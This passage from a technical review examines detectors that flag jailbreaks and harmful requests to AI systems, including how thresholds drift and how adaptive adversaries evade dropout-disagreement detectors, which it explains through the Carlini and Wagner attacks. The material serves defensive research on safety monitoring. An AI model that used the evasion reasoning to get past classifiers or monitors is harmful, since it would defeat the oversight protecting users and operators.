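Feng and colleagues tested their remedy of adding checked harmless examples to the training data by giving the Mahalanobis detector 20 harmless Swahili conversations. The share of Swahili conversations that the system wrongly flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall over the eight unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. The remedy needed very little data, at least for a source of false alarms as uniform as a language.

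This repair has a drawback that the experiment could not measure, because MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations. The 20 examples trained the detector to treat Swahili as normal, but they did not train the classifier to tell which Swahili requests are harmful. If the bank made the same repair, the detector might stop flagging the request for help writing fake texts while the classifier still scored it at 0.08. A safer repair would add labelled examples of harmful and harmless Swahili requests to the classifier's training data before updating the detector, which means finding or writing some harmful ones.

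Harmful requests in familiar wording would still get past such a detector, so it can only supplement a classifier.

### Learning only what is normal

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose a system, T3, that learns without harmful examples. It learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and treats any large departure from them as a threat. Three existing models convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. T3 then compares the prompt with its nearest neighbours in the safe collection, measuring, for example, whether it falls inside the region the safe prompts cover and how crowded that region is. A statistical model of these measurements produces the final score.

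On some benchmarks, T3 wrongly flagged far fewer safe prompts than other methods did. With a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive messages in the OffensEval benchmark, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. The next-best method, a commercial service called Perspective API, wrongly flagged 51.7%.

Part of that gap may reflect where the text came from rather than whether it was harmful. The harmful examples were social-media posts from the benchmark, while the safe ones were instructions to AI assistants from T3's own collection. Because the test included no harmless posts, a system could score well just by telling posts from instructions. The same doubt applies to T3's results across languages. T3 was trained only on English text, yet its AUROC for toxic text was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. If the safe prompts in that test were English, as the paper's general procedure implies,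 T3 could have identified many of the toxic ones by language alone.

Harmful requests sent to AI assistants were a harder test. T3's better version reached an AUROC of 0.97 on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, but only 0.68 on XSTest, a set of short, plainly worded prompts on which a specialised classifier called DuoGuard scored 0.84. On BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful exchanges, the best T3 result was 0.73 and DuoGuard's was 0.85. Many of these requests probably look typical.

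OR-Bench tests whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, one version of T3 wrongly flagged 22% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for a small version of Llama Guard 3. So T3 is not just detecting sensitive subjects. Using T3 to check replies every 20 tokens added at most 6% to the time a model took to generate them.

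### Retraining on whatever looks new

Yang and colleagues, whose tests showed Llama Guard missing most disguised prompts, built AdaptiveGuard, a classifier that updates itself when it encounters a new disguise. It starts from GPT-2, a language model with only 137 million parameters, and learns from about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts in plain language. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new prompt to the nearer of the two classes. If the distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it to train a small adapter.

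The test mixed 1,050 harmful prompts in ten kinds of disguise with 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe. The detector found 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5% of them. For a typical disguise, AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance after training on two examples, while Llama Guard needed four with the same procedure.

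The figures probably overstate how well the detector works. Yang and colleagues trained it with 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input, whereas MOOD's detectors were trained without any such examples. Every unfamiliar prompt in the test was also harmful, so a detector that responded to any odd format would have done just as well.

That matters more for a system that retrains itself than for one that passes messages to a reviewer. In the experiment, every prompt used for updating was a jailbreak, so learning to block it was always correct. In the bank's traffic, the first unfamiliar messages might be harmless questions in Swahili. If nobody checked them before the update, AdaptiveGuard could learn to block Swahili.

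Yang and colleagues also tried a disagreement score, the variance of predictions across several models or repeated passes with dropout, but it did worse than Mahalanobis distance. Of these studies, this comes closest to testing the bank's method, but they don't specify which of the two versions they ran. Variance also shrinks when the average prediction is close to 0 or 1, so a test of variance is weak evidence of how mutual information would have performed.

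### Describing the new category in words

Sometimes an operator can name the kind of request it worries about but has no examples. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) has a language model invent them. Given a label such as "harmful or illegal", the model writes 200 prompts that match it and 200 that don't, with a reply to each. PROOD converts every prompt and reply into embeddings, then fits one bell-shaped distribution to the pairs that match the label and another to the rest. It assigns a new exchange to whichever distribution makes it more likely.

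Reading the reply as well as the prompt can resolve ambiguity. Tint's example is a question about how to kill a child, which is alarming unless the reply is about stopping a "child process" on a computer. Replies can also reveal a request that the prompt disguises, since the model usually answers in plain language.

Tint measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On AdvBench, PROOD scored 0.934, against 0.871 for the best rival detector and 0.784 for GPT-4 acting as a classifier. On OR-Bench, GPT-4 scored 0.911, much closer to PROOD's 0.927 and higher than the rival detector. Specialised detectors therefore did not consistently outperform a general model, even one that is now several generations old.

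PROOD, which Tint describes as out-of-distribution detection, finds a category that somebody has already thought of. It could help the bank respond within hours to a fraud technique the bank had read about, but it could not help the bank notice one that nobody had described.

### Uncertainty in the model that answers

Two other studies look for uncertainty in the assistant instead of in a separate classifier. Both test the broader idea that dangerous requests produce uncertainty in a model, though neither uses repeated passes.

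Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, measured uncertainty in the first ten tokens of a reply. They reasoned that a safety-trained model answers harmless questions confidently and refuses plainly harmful ones just as confidently, often with a stock phrase, while a successful jailbreak makes it produce text that its training to answer or refuse didn't prepare it for. Their system, SENTRY, gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence.

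With Llama 3 8B, the typical score was 0.15 after harmless prompts, 0.12 after plainly harmful ones and 0.44 after jailbreaks. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY detected successful jailbreaks with an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a small Llama Guard 3 model. But Llama Guard saw only the same ten tokens, and Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more text to work.

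SENTRY's threshold also allows far more false alarms than MOOD's, flagging about one harmless prompt in four. And the method depends on the model having learned to refuse. On Vicuna, which has little safety training and answered most plainly harmful requests, scores after jailbreaks were no higher than after harmless prompts.

Rubenbauer and colleagues say they measure epistemic uncertainty, but a single pass cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity. A reply to a harmless request for a poem could begin in many good ways, so its first tokens would have high entropy too. The study also applied its disguises only to harmful requests. A harmless request with random words scattered through it might have raised the score just as much.

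The second study ran something close to that missing check, and its detector failed. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted a middle layer's output at every token of a prompt into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. They then measured whether the entropy of those predictions tended to rise or fall over the course of the prompt.

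The trend separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 for Gemma 7B. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. These are worse than chance, meaning the harmless lookalikes usually had more suspicious scores than the harmful prompts.

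Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They regard the result as a diagnosis of the signal and point out that most real traffic is routine. That is fair, but reviewers most need help with lookalikes. For example, a fraud-awareness trainer and a fraudster may send the bank almost the same message. Nikolenko and colleagues also say that their entropy is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty, so the failure does not carry over directly to mutual information. It does show that a convincing test needs harmless requests that look as odd or as alarming as the harmful ones.

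### How far to trust the classifier's own confidence

A disagreement detector would be less necessary if classifiers gave middling probabilities whenever they were likely to be wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether they do this, using about 1,400 items from seven existing safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. It compared six general language models with four specialised guard models.

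All six general models were overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. The guards were better calibrated, with errors of 0.08 to 0.18, although two of them had trained on data related to some of the benchmarks. Lek and colleagues report an error of 0.14 for Qwen3Guard, a more recent guard. Their own model reduced the error to 0.09 by estimating how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting the label directly.

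Better calibration did not always mean fewer misses. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless items but missed 35% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma missed 50%, mainly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard was more balanced, with 13% false alarms and 11% misses. The best general model, Qwen2.5 32B, had 19% false alarms and 9% misses on a slightly wider set of items. As in Tint's results, neither general nor specialised models were consistently better.

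A model's confidence can be useful even when it is too high, as long as the model is less confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers. Qwen2.5 32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% when Hu set aside the half of the items on which it was least confident. The error rate of OLMo 2 7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error of every general model, but it could not change these results because it does not change how the items rank by confidence.

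Hu also tried a form of repeated pass that takes little compute, sampling five answers from each general model and measuring how often they agreed. For all six models, agreement was worse at ranking errors than the probability from a single pass. This is further reason not to build a detector by counting verdicts, but each model's samples came from one fixed network, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement between different versions of a classifier would work.

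Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and tested four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve cases, the model's main type of error switched between false alarms and misses. This is a warning for detectors that reword the prompt between passes, because passes with swapped letters would disagree due to a bias towards one letter, even when the request was familiar.

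### The test that is missing

None of these studies measured mutual information from dropout passes on a misuse classifier for a language model. Yang and colleagues used variance, Feng and colleagues used the highest score in an ensemble, and Hu counted sampled answers. Support for the bank's detector therefore comes from work on image classifiers and a few small text classifiers, and from the theory behind the score.

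The indirect evidence is discouraging. Adapters on one model gave highly correlated answers in MOOD, and dropout passes through a single adapter would probably vary even less. Mahalanobis distance beat the disagreement method in both studies that compared them. But the disagreement methods in those studies were crude and discarded information that mutual information would use.

The missing test would not take much work. Feng and colleagues have released their data and code, and they train their adapters with 10% dropout, so anyone who repeats the training could leave dropout on while classifying requests and record the probability from each pass. The fairest comparison would add mutual information to the classifier in the same way as the other detectors, at the same 1% false-positive rate, and check whether recall on jailbreaks rises above 46.3%. It should also include harmful Swahili requests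 alongside the harmless ones, because a detector that scores both equally can pick out Swahili but can't help a reviewer tell which requests are harmful.

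## How many useful flags does a review team get?

Suppose a detector catches 40% of a new kind of harmful request and flags only 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 96% of its flags will be false alarms, because 1% of the harmless requests is far more than 40% of the harmful ones.

### From a score to a queue

If the bank's assistant receives a million messages a month and the reviewers can read about 10,000, the review budget is 1%. As before, the bank sets its threshold at the disagreement score that only 1% of known harmless messages exceed, and sends every message above it to the reviewers. For a budget α, the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the harmless scores. The bank needs no harmful examples to find it, which helps when the aim is to catch kinds of request that nobody has seen. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring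 Benchmark*, also set thresholds on harmless conversations alone, because this fixes the false-positive rate however common misuse is. A team's capacity limits all flags, not only the false ones, but when misuse is rare, nearly all flags are false, so the two limits are almost the same.

The score needs enough distinct values for this to work. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave its highest score to about a quarter of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep it within a 10% budget. A detector that counts yes/no verdicts has the same weakness, since five verdicts can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. If 3% of harmless messages split 3–2, the bank must flag at least 3% of harmless traffic or nothing. Mutual information computed from probabilities rarely gives so many messages the same score.

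The sample of harmless messages also has to be large. A 1% threshold set from 200 messages depends on the two or three highest scores, so one odd message can shift it a lot, whereas a threshold set from 10,000 depends on the top hundred.

### The arithmetic of rare requests

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's million messages are harmful and of a new kind. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. At a 40% true-positive rate, it flags 400 of the harmful ones. (Under the same false-positive limit, Feng and colleagues' classifiers averaged between 37% and 46%, with and without added detectors.) The reviewers get 10,390 messages, of which 3.8% are harmful. At two minutes a message, the review takes about 350 hours and finds one harmful request every 52 minutes on average.

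In general, if π is the share of traffic that is harmful, r the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

useful share of flags = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The table keeps the same detector and changes only how rare the harmful requests are.

| Harmful requests per million | True flags | False flags | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |
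| 100 | 40 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |

Reviewers read about the same number of messages in every row, but the number of harmful ones they find varies. Even when only 3.8% of flagged messages are harmful, reviewers do much better than they would without a detector. A random sample of 10,390 messages would contain about ten harmful ones, so the detector helps reviewers find nearly 40 times as many per hour of reading.

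In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, and the same is true for the bank. If its detector caught all 1,000 harmful requests, the useful share of flags would rise only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% and still catching 400 would raise it to 29%. The bank can't get that second improvement just by raising the threshold, because the detector would then catch fewer harmful requests.

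Benchmarks can hide this problem when a large share of their prompts are harmful. In a test set that is half harmful, 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. AdaptiveGuard, the classifier that retrains itself on unfamiliar prompts, was tested on a set where about half the prompts were disguised attacks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, fewer than 3% would be correct if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate instead of the F1 score.

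The bank also can't tell from the queue how many harmful requests the detector misses. Reviewers can count the harmful requests among the flags, but the other 600 are scattered among nearly 990,000 messages that nobody reads. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about six of them, enough to show that the detector misses some but far too few to estimate the true-positive rate precisely.

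### A stronger model in front of the reviewers

The cheapest way to improve the queue is to have a stronger model read the flags before the review team does. Suppose it forwards 90% of the harmful requests it sees and 5% of the harmless ones. The bank could keep the first-stage threshold as it is, or lower it to catch 70% of harmful requests while flagging 10% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Messages for the second model | False flags for reviewers | Harmful requests found | Useful share |
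|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | None | 9,990 | 400 | 3.8% |
| Detector, then second model | 10,390 | 500 | 360 | 42% |
| Lower threshold, then second model | 100,600 | 4,995 | 630 | 11% |

The last arrangement finds over 50% more harmful requests than the detector alone, and reviewers read about half as many messages. These invented rates assume that the second model does as well on messages unfamiliar to the detector as on other messages. If it sent reviewers 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, the share of useful flags in the second row would drop from 42% to 11%. A second model trained on the same English examples might perform that poorly, but a general language model that reads Swahili well could probably clear most of the bank's Swahili flags.

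Anthropic has tested this arrangement at scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those the small one flags. A flag from the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the system can tolerate many more false alarms at that stage. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

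The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that adds almost no computing because it uses numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. In a month-long trial on live traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The system used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. Hired testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the system, the lowest rate of any system in the paper.

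These figures don't show what share of flags are useful, because Cunningham and colleagues report how often the system refused live requests but not how many of the 500 were harmful.

In the first version of their system, the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, even though it was a third of the size of the larger one, because it had to process everything. Running it in full five times would multiply that cost by five, so a disagreement detector at this stage would have to confine its randomness to the last layers. The probe and the external classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, and averaging the probe with a classifier improved detection more than averaging the two classifiers. This fits the evidence that copies of one model share too many mistakes to be good second opinions.

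### An early test on news comments

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how a classifier and human moderators can divide the work of moderating online comments. The researchers trained BERT to recognise toxic comments in discussions between Wikipedia editors, then applied it to comments on about 50 English-language news sites, where the subjects and vocabulary were different.

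They compared five methods:

- a single ordinary network
- Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- SNGP, which alters one network so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data
- an ensemble of SNGP networks

On Wikipedia, all five had an AUROC of about 0.97 for telling toxic comments from the rest. On the news sites, the AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.78 with ordinary training, and to about 0.80 with a training method designed for rare classes. None of the uncertainty methods prevented the drop.

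Accuracy rose over the same change, from about 92% to 96% for the single network. Toxic comments made up 9.6% of the Wikipedia data but only 2.5% of the news data. Accuracy is nearly useless for judging a detector of rare requests, because a classifier that called every news comment harmless would have been right 97.5% of the time.

Kivlichan and colleagues then asked which comments people should check. One ranking put the highest predicted toxicity first. The other put the highest uncertainty first, which they defined as p(1 − p), where p is the average probability of toxicity. To compare rankings, they defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed items that the classifier had got wrong. It has a simple relation to the accuracy of the whole system:

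system accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency

The final decision is right if the classifier was right or a reviewer corrected its mistake. Review therefore raises accuracy by the share of items reviewed, α, times the share of those items that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier is right on 96.3% of comments, people review 1%, and the classifier got half of those wrong, system accuracy is 96.8%. Reviewing 1% of comments can add at most one percentage point.

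Kivlichan and colleagues found that ranking by uncertainty gave a better combined AUROC than ranking by toxicity at every review budget they tried, from 0.1% to 20%. On Wikipedia comments, switching to it helped more than any change of network. They report a gain of more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency. On the news comments, ranking by toxicity was more efficient in a narrow range of budgets around 2% of the traffic. They suggest that this is because the classifier raised more false alarms than it missed toxic comments, so its most confident alarms included many mistakes. Correcting false alarms is useful, but it doesn't find the harmful messages that a classifier has let through.

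The study provides little evidence about disagreement because its score, p(1 − p), measures total uncertainty. For a yes/no classifier, this score ranks messages exactly as predictive entropy does. The bank's ambiguous English letter scores 0.25 and the Swahili message 0.13. The Swahili message would still score 0.13 if all five passes had returned 0.16, because the score depends only on their average. Repeated passes could therefore help only by improving that average, and they made little difference to how well the score identified the classifier's own mistakes on news comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect, dropout scored 0.37, the single network 0.36 and the ensemble of ten 0.35.

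The identity also assumes that reviewers are never wrong, and their mistakes matter a great deal when few flags are useful. Suppose the bank's reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful requests in the queue and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. From the original 10,390 flags, they would stop 360 harmful requests and block about 500 harmless ones. If blocking a harmless request counted as much as missing a harmful one, the review team would make the system less accurate.

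Some messages have no answer that all reviewers would accept. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a moderation model can be most confident on the posts that people disagree about most, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. A team that reviews only the model's low-confidence posts would then miss the contested ones. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) reports that, in a panel of AI agents, the pattern of disagreement identified contested posts better than the amount of disagreement did. The paper does not yet include a test with human reviewers.

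### When a review is worth its cost

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but missing a fraud request is much worse than wasting two minutes on a review. A review is worthwhile on average when the chance that it corrects an error, multiplied by the harm from that error, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. In the bank's queue, where one flag in 26 is useful, the harm from a missed request must be at least 26 times the cost of a review, which is probably true of fraud. If only 100 requests per million were harmful, it would have to be about 250 times the cost, which might still justify reviewing requests for help with weapons but not requests for rude jokes.

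Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, build a system around this trade-off. A language model classifies a post, and a much smaller model estimates how likely that classification is to be right. The smaller model uses the language model's label probabilities, its stated confidence, and any report that the evidence or the policy was unclear. The system escalates the post when the estimate falls below a threshold chosen to minimise cost.

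On a set of English texts with GPT-4o mini as the classifier, the best score based only on the probabilities led to 331 escalations and a reported cost of $132. The method reduced these to 148 escalations and $38. Trusting the classifier every time cost $127, so by this measure, escalating based on the probabilities alone was worse than never escalating. The results were mixed on a set of 1,500 videos, where some models gained nothing.

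The $38 figure is too low, though, because the cost formula adds the cost of each error the system misses and also subtracts the cost of each error it catches, so a caught error counts twice. The published figures imply that the system caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test. Adding up only the reviews and the missed errors gives a little over $120, hardly less than $127. The break-even rule would predict this small saving, because Bachar and colleagues assume that a review costs 64% as much as an error, and about two-thirds of the escalated posts were errors. After the correction, the system still costs less than simple confidence, which would have cost around $220.

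Their labels for unclear cases may be more useful to a review team. A post with too little evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while a post that the rules don't cover prompts a change to the rules. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a way to rank outputs when a team can't review everything, based on how likely the output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about an error, what is at stake, and how much work it takes to check. For the bank, a strange message about a large pending transfer would come before an equally strange one about opening hours.

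### Thresholds that drift

All these calculations assume that a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate delivers 1%. On real traffic it may not.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. On one set of these real prompts, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it monitored. On a second set, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of the prompts.

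Each threshold was set from only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set from equally small samples of real prompts also did better, which suggests that the kind of prompt was the cause. If the false-flag rate at the bank's 1% threshold rose by the same factor as in MTK's worst case, reviewers would face about 54,000 false flags instead of 10,000. If they had time to read only about a fifth of the queue, they would find about 76 of the 400 harmful requests in it.

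When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real traffic, false-positive rates returned to roughly 5%, but detection rates fell. With Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve families of attack dropped from 96.5% to 57%. With false positives limited to 1%, no detector of this kind caught more than 42% of attacks on average. At that limit, MTK caught only 17% with Llama 3, even though its AUROC was 0.96. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more traffic than a review team could read.

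Lowering the threshold slightly can also greatly increase detection. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly nine in ten of those attacks had scored just below the original threshold.

Other detectors show the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds at which a text-similarity detector raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new harmless tasks, the detector flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. A false-alarm rate above about 1.5% would probably have produced at least one alarm in the original 192 replies, so the change of tasks must have raised the rate. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in language models, found that its normal readings varied widely between subjects such as mathematics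 and news summaries. Triggered cases still stood out in every subject, so it recommends keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on representative traffic. This advice is sound, but MTK's loss of detection shows that resetting the threshold can make a detector miss cases it used to catch.

### Why unfamiliarity makes drift worse

A classifier raises more false alarms when new harmless traffic happens to look harmful, but an unfamiliarity detector does so whenever the traffic looks new, which drifting traffic does almost by definition. That is why adding Mahalanobis distance to Feng and colleagues' classifier raised its false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations from none to 98%.

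If the bank opened a branch in Kenya and 1% of its harmless traffic switched to Swahili, a detector that behaved like the Mahalanobis distance one would flag about 9,800 of those messages. That would nearly double the review queue and cut the share of useful flags from 3.8% to 2%. Disagreement might rise less on Swahili, since the passes can agree on unfamiliar messages, but a disagreement detector that never flagged Swahili messages would also miss the fraud request.

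The results in *Beyond AUROC* only partly fit this explanation. Tehabsim and colleagues conclude that MTK responds more to departures from the usual harmless pattern than to harmfulness itself. Both MTK and perplexity drifted badly, but two detectors that compare prompts with harmful examples also drifted, one of them to 30%. So although unfamiliarity detectors are more exposed in principle, old thresholds are unreliable for every kind of detector.

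MTK's threshold had another flaw that the bank could easily repeat. The detector compares each prompt with a set of reference examples, some of which come from Dolly, the collection that also supplied the calibration prompts. The calibration prompts were therefore unusually familiar and scored low, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. If the bank set its threshold using messages from the classifier's training set, the passes would probably agree more than they would on new messages, and the threshold would again be too low. The bank should use recent messages that were not in the training set, and recalibrate whenever the product, its customers or the classifier changes.

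The bank could instead send the highest-scoring 1% of each day's traffic to review, whatever the scores are. This is close to what Kivlichan and colleagues simulated, and it keeps the queue at a fixed length, but drift would then reduce detection. If the Kenyan customers' 9,800 messages scored above everything else, they would fill almost all of a queue of 10,000, and most of the harmful requests that used to reach reviewers would be left out. An adversary could crowd the queue in the same way on purpose. A separate threshold for each language would keep the Swahili messages from filling the queue, since only the highest-scoring ones would go to review, but the bank can set one only after it has collected enough harmless Swahili to know what is normal.

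## Does the signal survive an adversary who knows about it?

In tests on images, adversaries who knew about a disagreement detector could usually evade it, but they had to alter the image more or accept a lower chance of fooling the classifier. Someone writing a request to get past a misuse classifier faces different limits from someone altering an image, so only part of this evidence applies to misuse detection.

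How well the signal survives depends largely on what the adversary knows. An unaware adversary doesn't know a detector is present and tries to fool only the classifier, while an adaptive adversary knows how the detector works and tries to fool both at once.

### Why randomness does not remove the blind spots

A harmful message evades both the classifier and the disagreement detector if nearly all versions of the classifier label it harmless with high confidence. The adversary can't predict which units dropout will switch off, but this hardly matters if the message works for almost any selection of units. Running more passes only brings the disagreement score closer to its long-run value, which is low for such a message.

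Suppose the bank's classifier gives two fraud requests a probability of 0.02 when dropout is off. One in five of the dropout versions returns 0.90 instead for the first request, but only one in a hundred does for the second. A single 0.90 among five or twenty passes pushes the disagreement score above the bank's review threshold of 0.10.

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that return 0.90 | 20% | 1% |
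| Chance of review with 5 passes | 67% | 5% |
| Chance of review with 20 passes | 99% | 18% |
| Long-run score | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Extra passes make review of the first request almost certain. They also seem to help with the second, but only because one odd pass in a small batch overstates its score. With thousands of passes, the score would settle at 0.04, and the bank would never review that request unless it lowered the threshold for everyone.

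Because of the ceiling on mutual information, a message with a low enough average probability of harm automatically has a low disagreement score, so the adversary doesn't have to work on the two separately. But the detector does make the adversary fool nearly all versions of the classifier, where fooling one used to be enough.

### The first dropout detector

Researchers first proposed dropout disagreement as a defence against adversarial examples, the slightly altered images described earlier. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues argued in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that the alterations push an image away from the range of natural images, and that the network's behaviour on such an image should look abnormal. Smith and Gal made a similar argument a year later.

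One method for detecting altered images used two scores. A density score measured how close an image's last-layer features were to those of training images with the same predicted label. The density score works poorly when an altered image's features are close to those of the wrong class, so the method added a dropout score, the variance of the predictions over 50 passes. A simple classifier combining them reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93 on several standard tasks. The comparison images included some with random noise, which made the test harder. These figures are for the combination, so they don't show how much the dropout score contributed.

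Two other papers from that year also reported encouraging results. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that predictive entropy could separate altered digits from ordinary ones, and suggested uncertainty as a viable way to identify adversarial examples. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) found that uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack. However, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Bayes* that this second paper tested only a weak single-step attack on handwritten digits.

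Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten proposed detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' two scores, which it tested separately. The dropout score, computed from 30 passes, caught 96% of the digits altered by two weak attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Against a stronger attack by an adversary unaware of the detector, it caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

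Carlini and Wagner then attacked the network and the detector together. On the first attempt, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced this to a numerical problem in their attack, and after they redesigned it, it succeeded 98% of the time. The attack works for the same reason as in the bank example. If many random versions of a network make the same mistake on an image, the versions the detector runs will probably make it too.

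The dropout detector did force the attack to change images more. Carlini and Wagner measured the change to each image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. Fooling an undefended digit classifier took an average change of 2.05, and fooling the dropout detector as well took 3.68. If black is 0 and white is 1, that is like changing every pixel by 13% of the range instead of 7%, and the larger change is just noticeable to people. On photographs, the required change was five times as large as without the detector, but it was still only about 2% per colour value and invisible.

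Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest change that any of the ten detectors required, although they report 3.81 for Feinman and colleagues' density score on digits. But the density score was useless on photographs, where 80% of altered images scored as more typical than the originals. The dropout score was still the strongest of the ten overall.

The adaptive attack also worked without access to the target network. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different subsets of the data, altered digits to fool one, and tested the altered digits on the other. They fooled the second network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were about 15% larger. An image that fools many random versions of one network tends to fool a separately trained network.

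They saw this as a partial success for dropout, which made a network whose parameters the adversary knows almost as hard to attack as one whose parameters are secret. They considered the dropout score the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, and the most promising direction for further work. But they thought a secure version would need networks whose errors don't carry over from one to another. That would be hard to achieve with adapters on one language model.

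### More faithful Bayesian methods

Feng, Rudner and colleagues tested whether the problem came from dropout, a crude way of sampling the networks that fit the training data, and found little evidence that it did. They also corrected one of the main results that had supported mutual information.

Smith and Gal reported an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 for detecting altered photographs of cats and dogs. Feng, Rudner and colleagues later found three mistakes in the code. It converted scores into probabilities twice, which interfered with the attack. It also cropped the noisy comparison photographs incorrectly and let statistics leak between images in the same test batch. As a result, the network had misleadingly low uncertainty about the noisy photographs, which made the altered ones stand out. After the mistakes were corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage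 over predictive entropy. The criticism does not apply to Smith and Gal's separate experiments with blended digits.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues then attacked four kinds of Bayesian network. One used dropout, and another used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the plausible networks far more faithfully but is very slow and practical only for small ones. Each test set was half ordinary images and half altered ones. The detector discarded the most uncertain images first, and its score was the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all discard rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always discarded the ordinary images first 12.5%.

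On digits, the dropout network scored 25% when the attack targeted only the label and 27% when it also targeted uncertainty, while the Hamiltonian network scored 63% and 60%. On small pictures of clothing, the dropout network scored 32% and 29%, and the Hamiltonian network scored 48% and 41%. The paper's summary that every method failed is slightly too strong for the Hamiltonian network, which stayed above chance on digits, but a large misuse classifier can't use that method.

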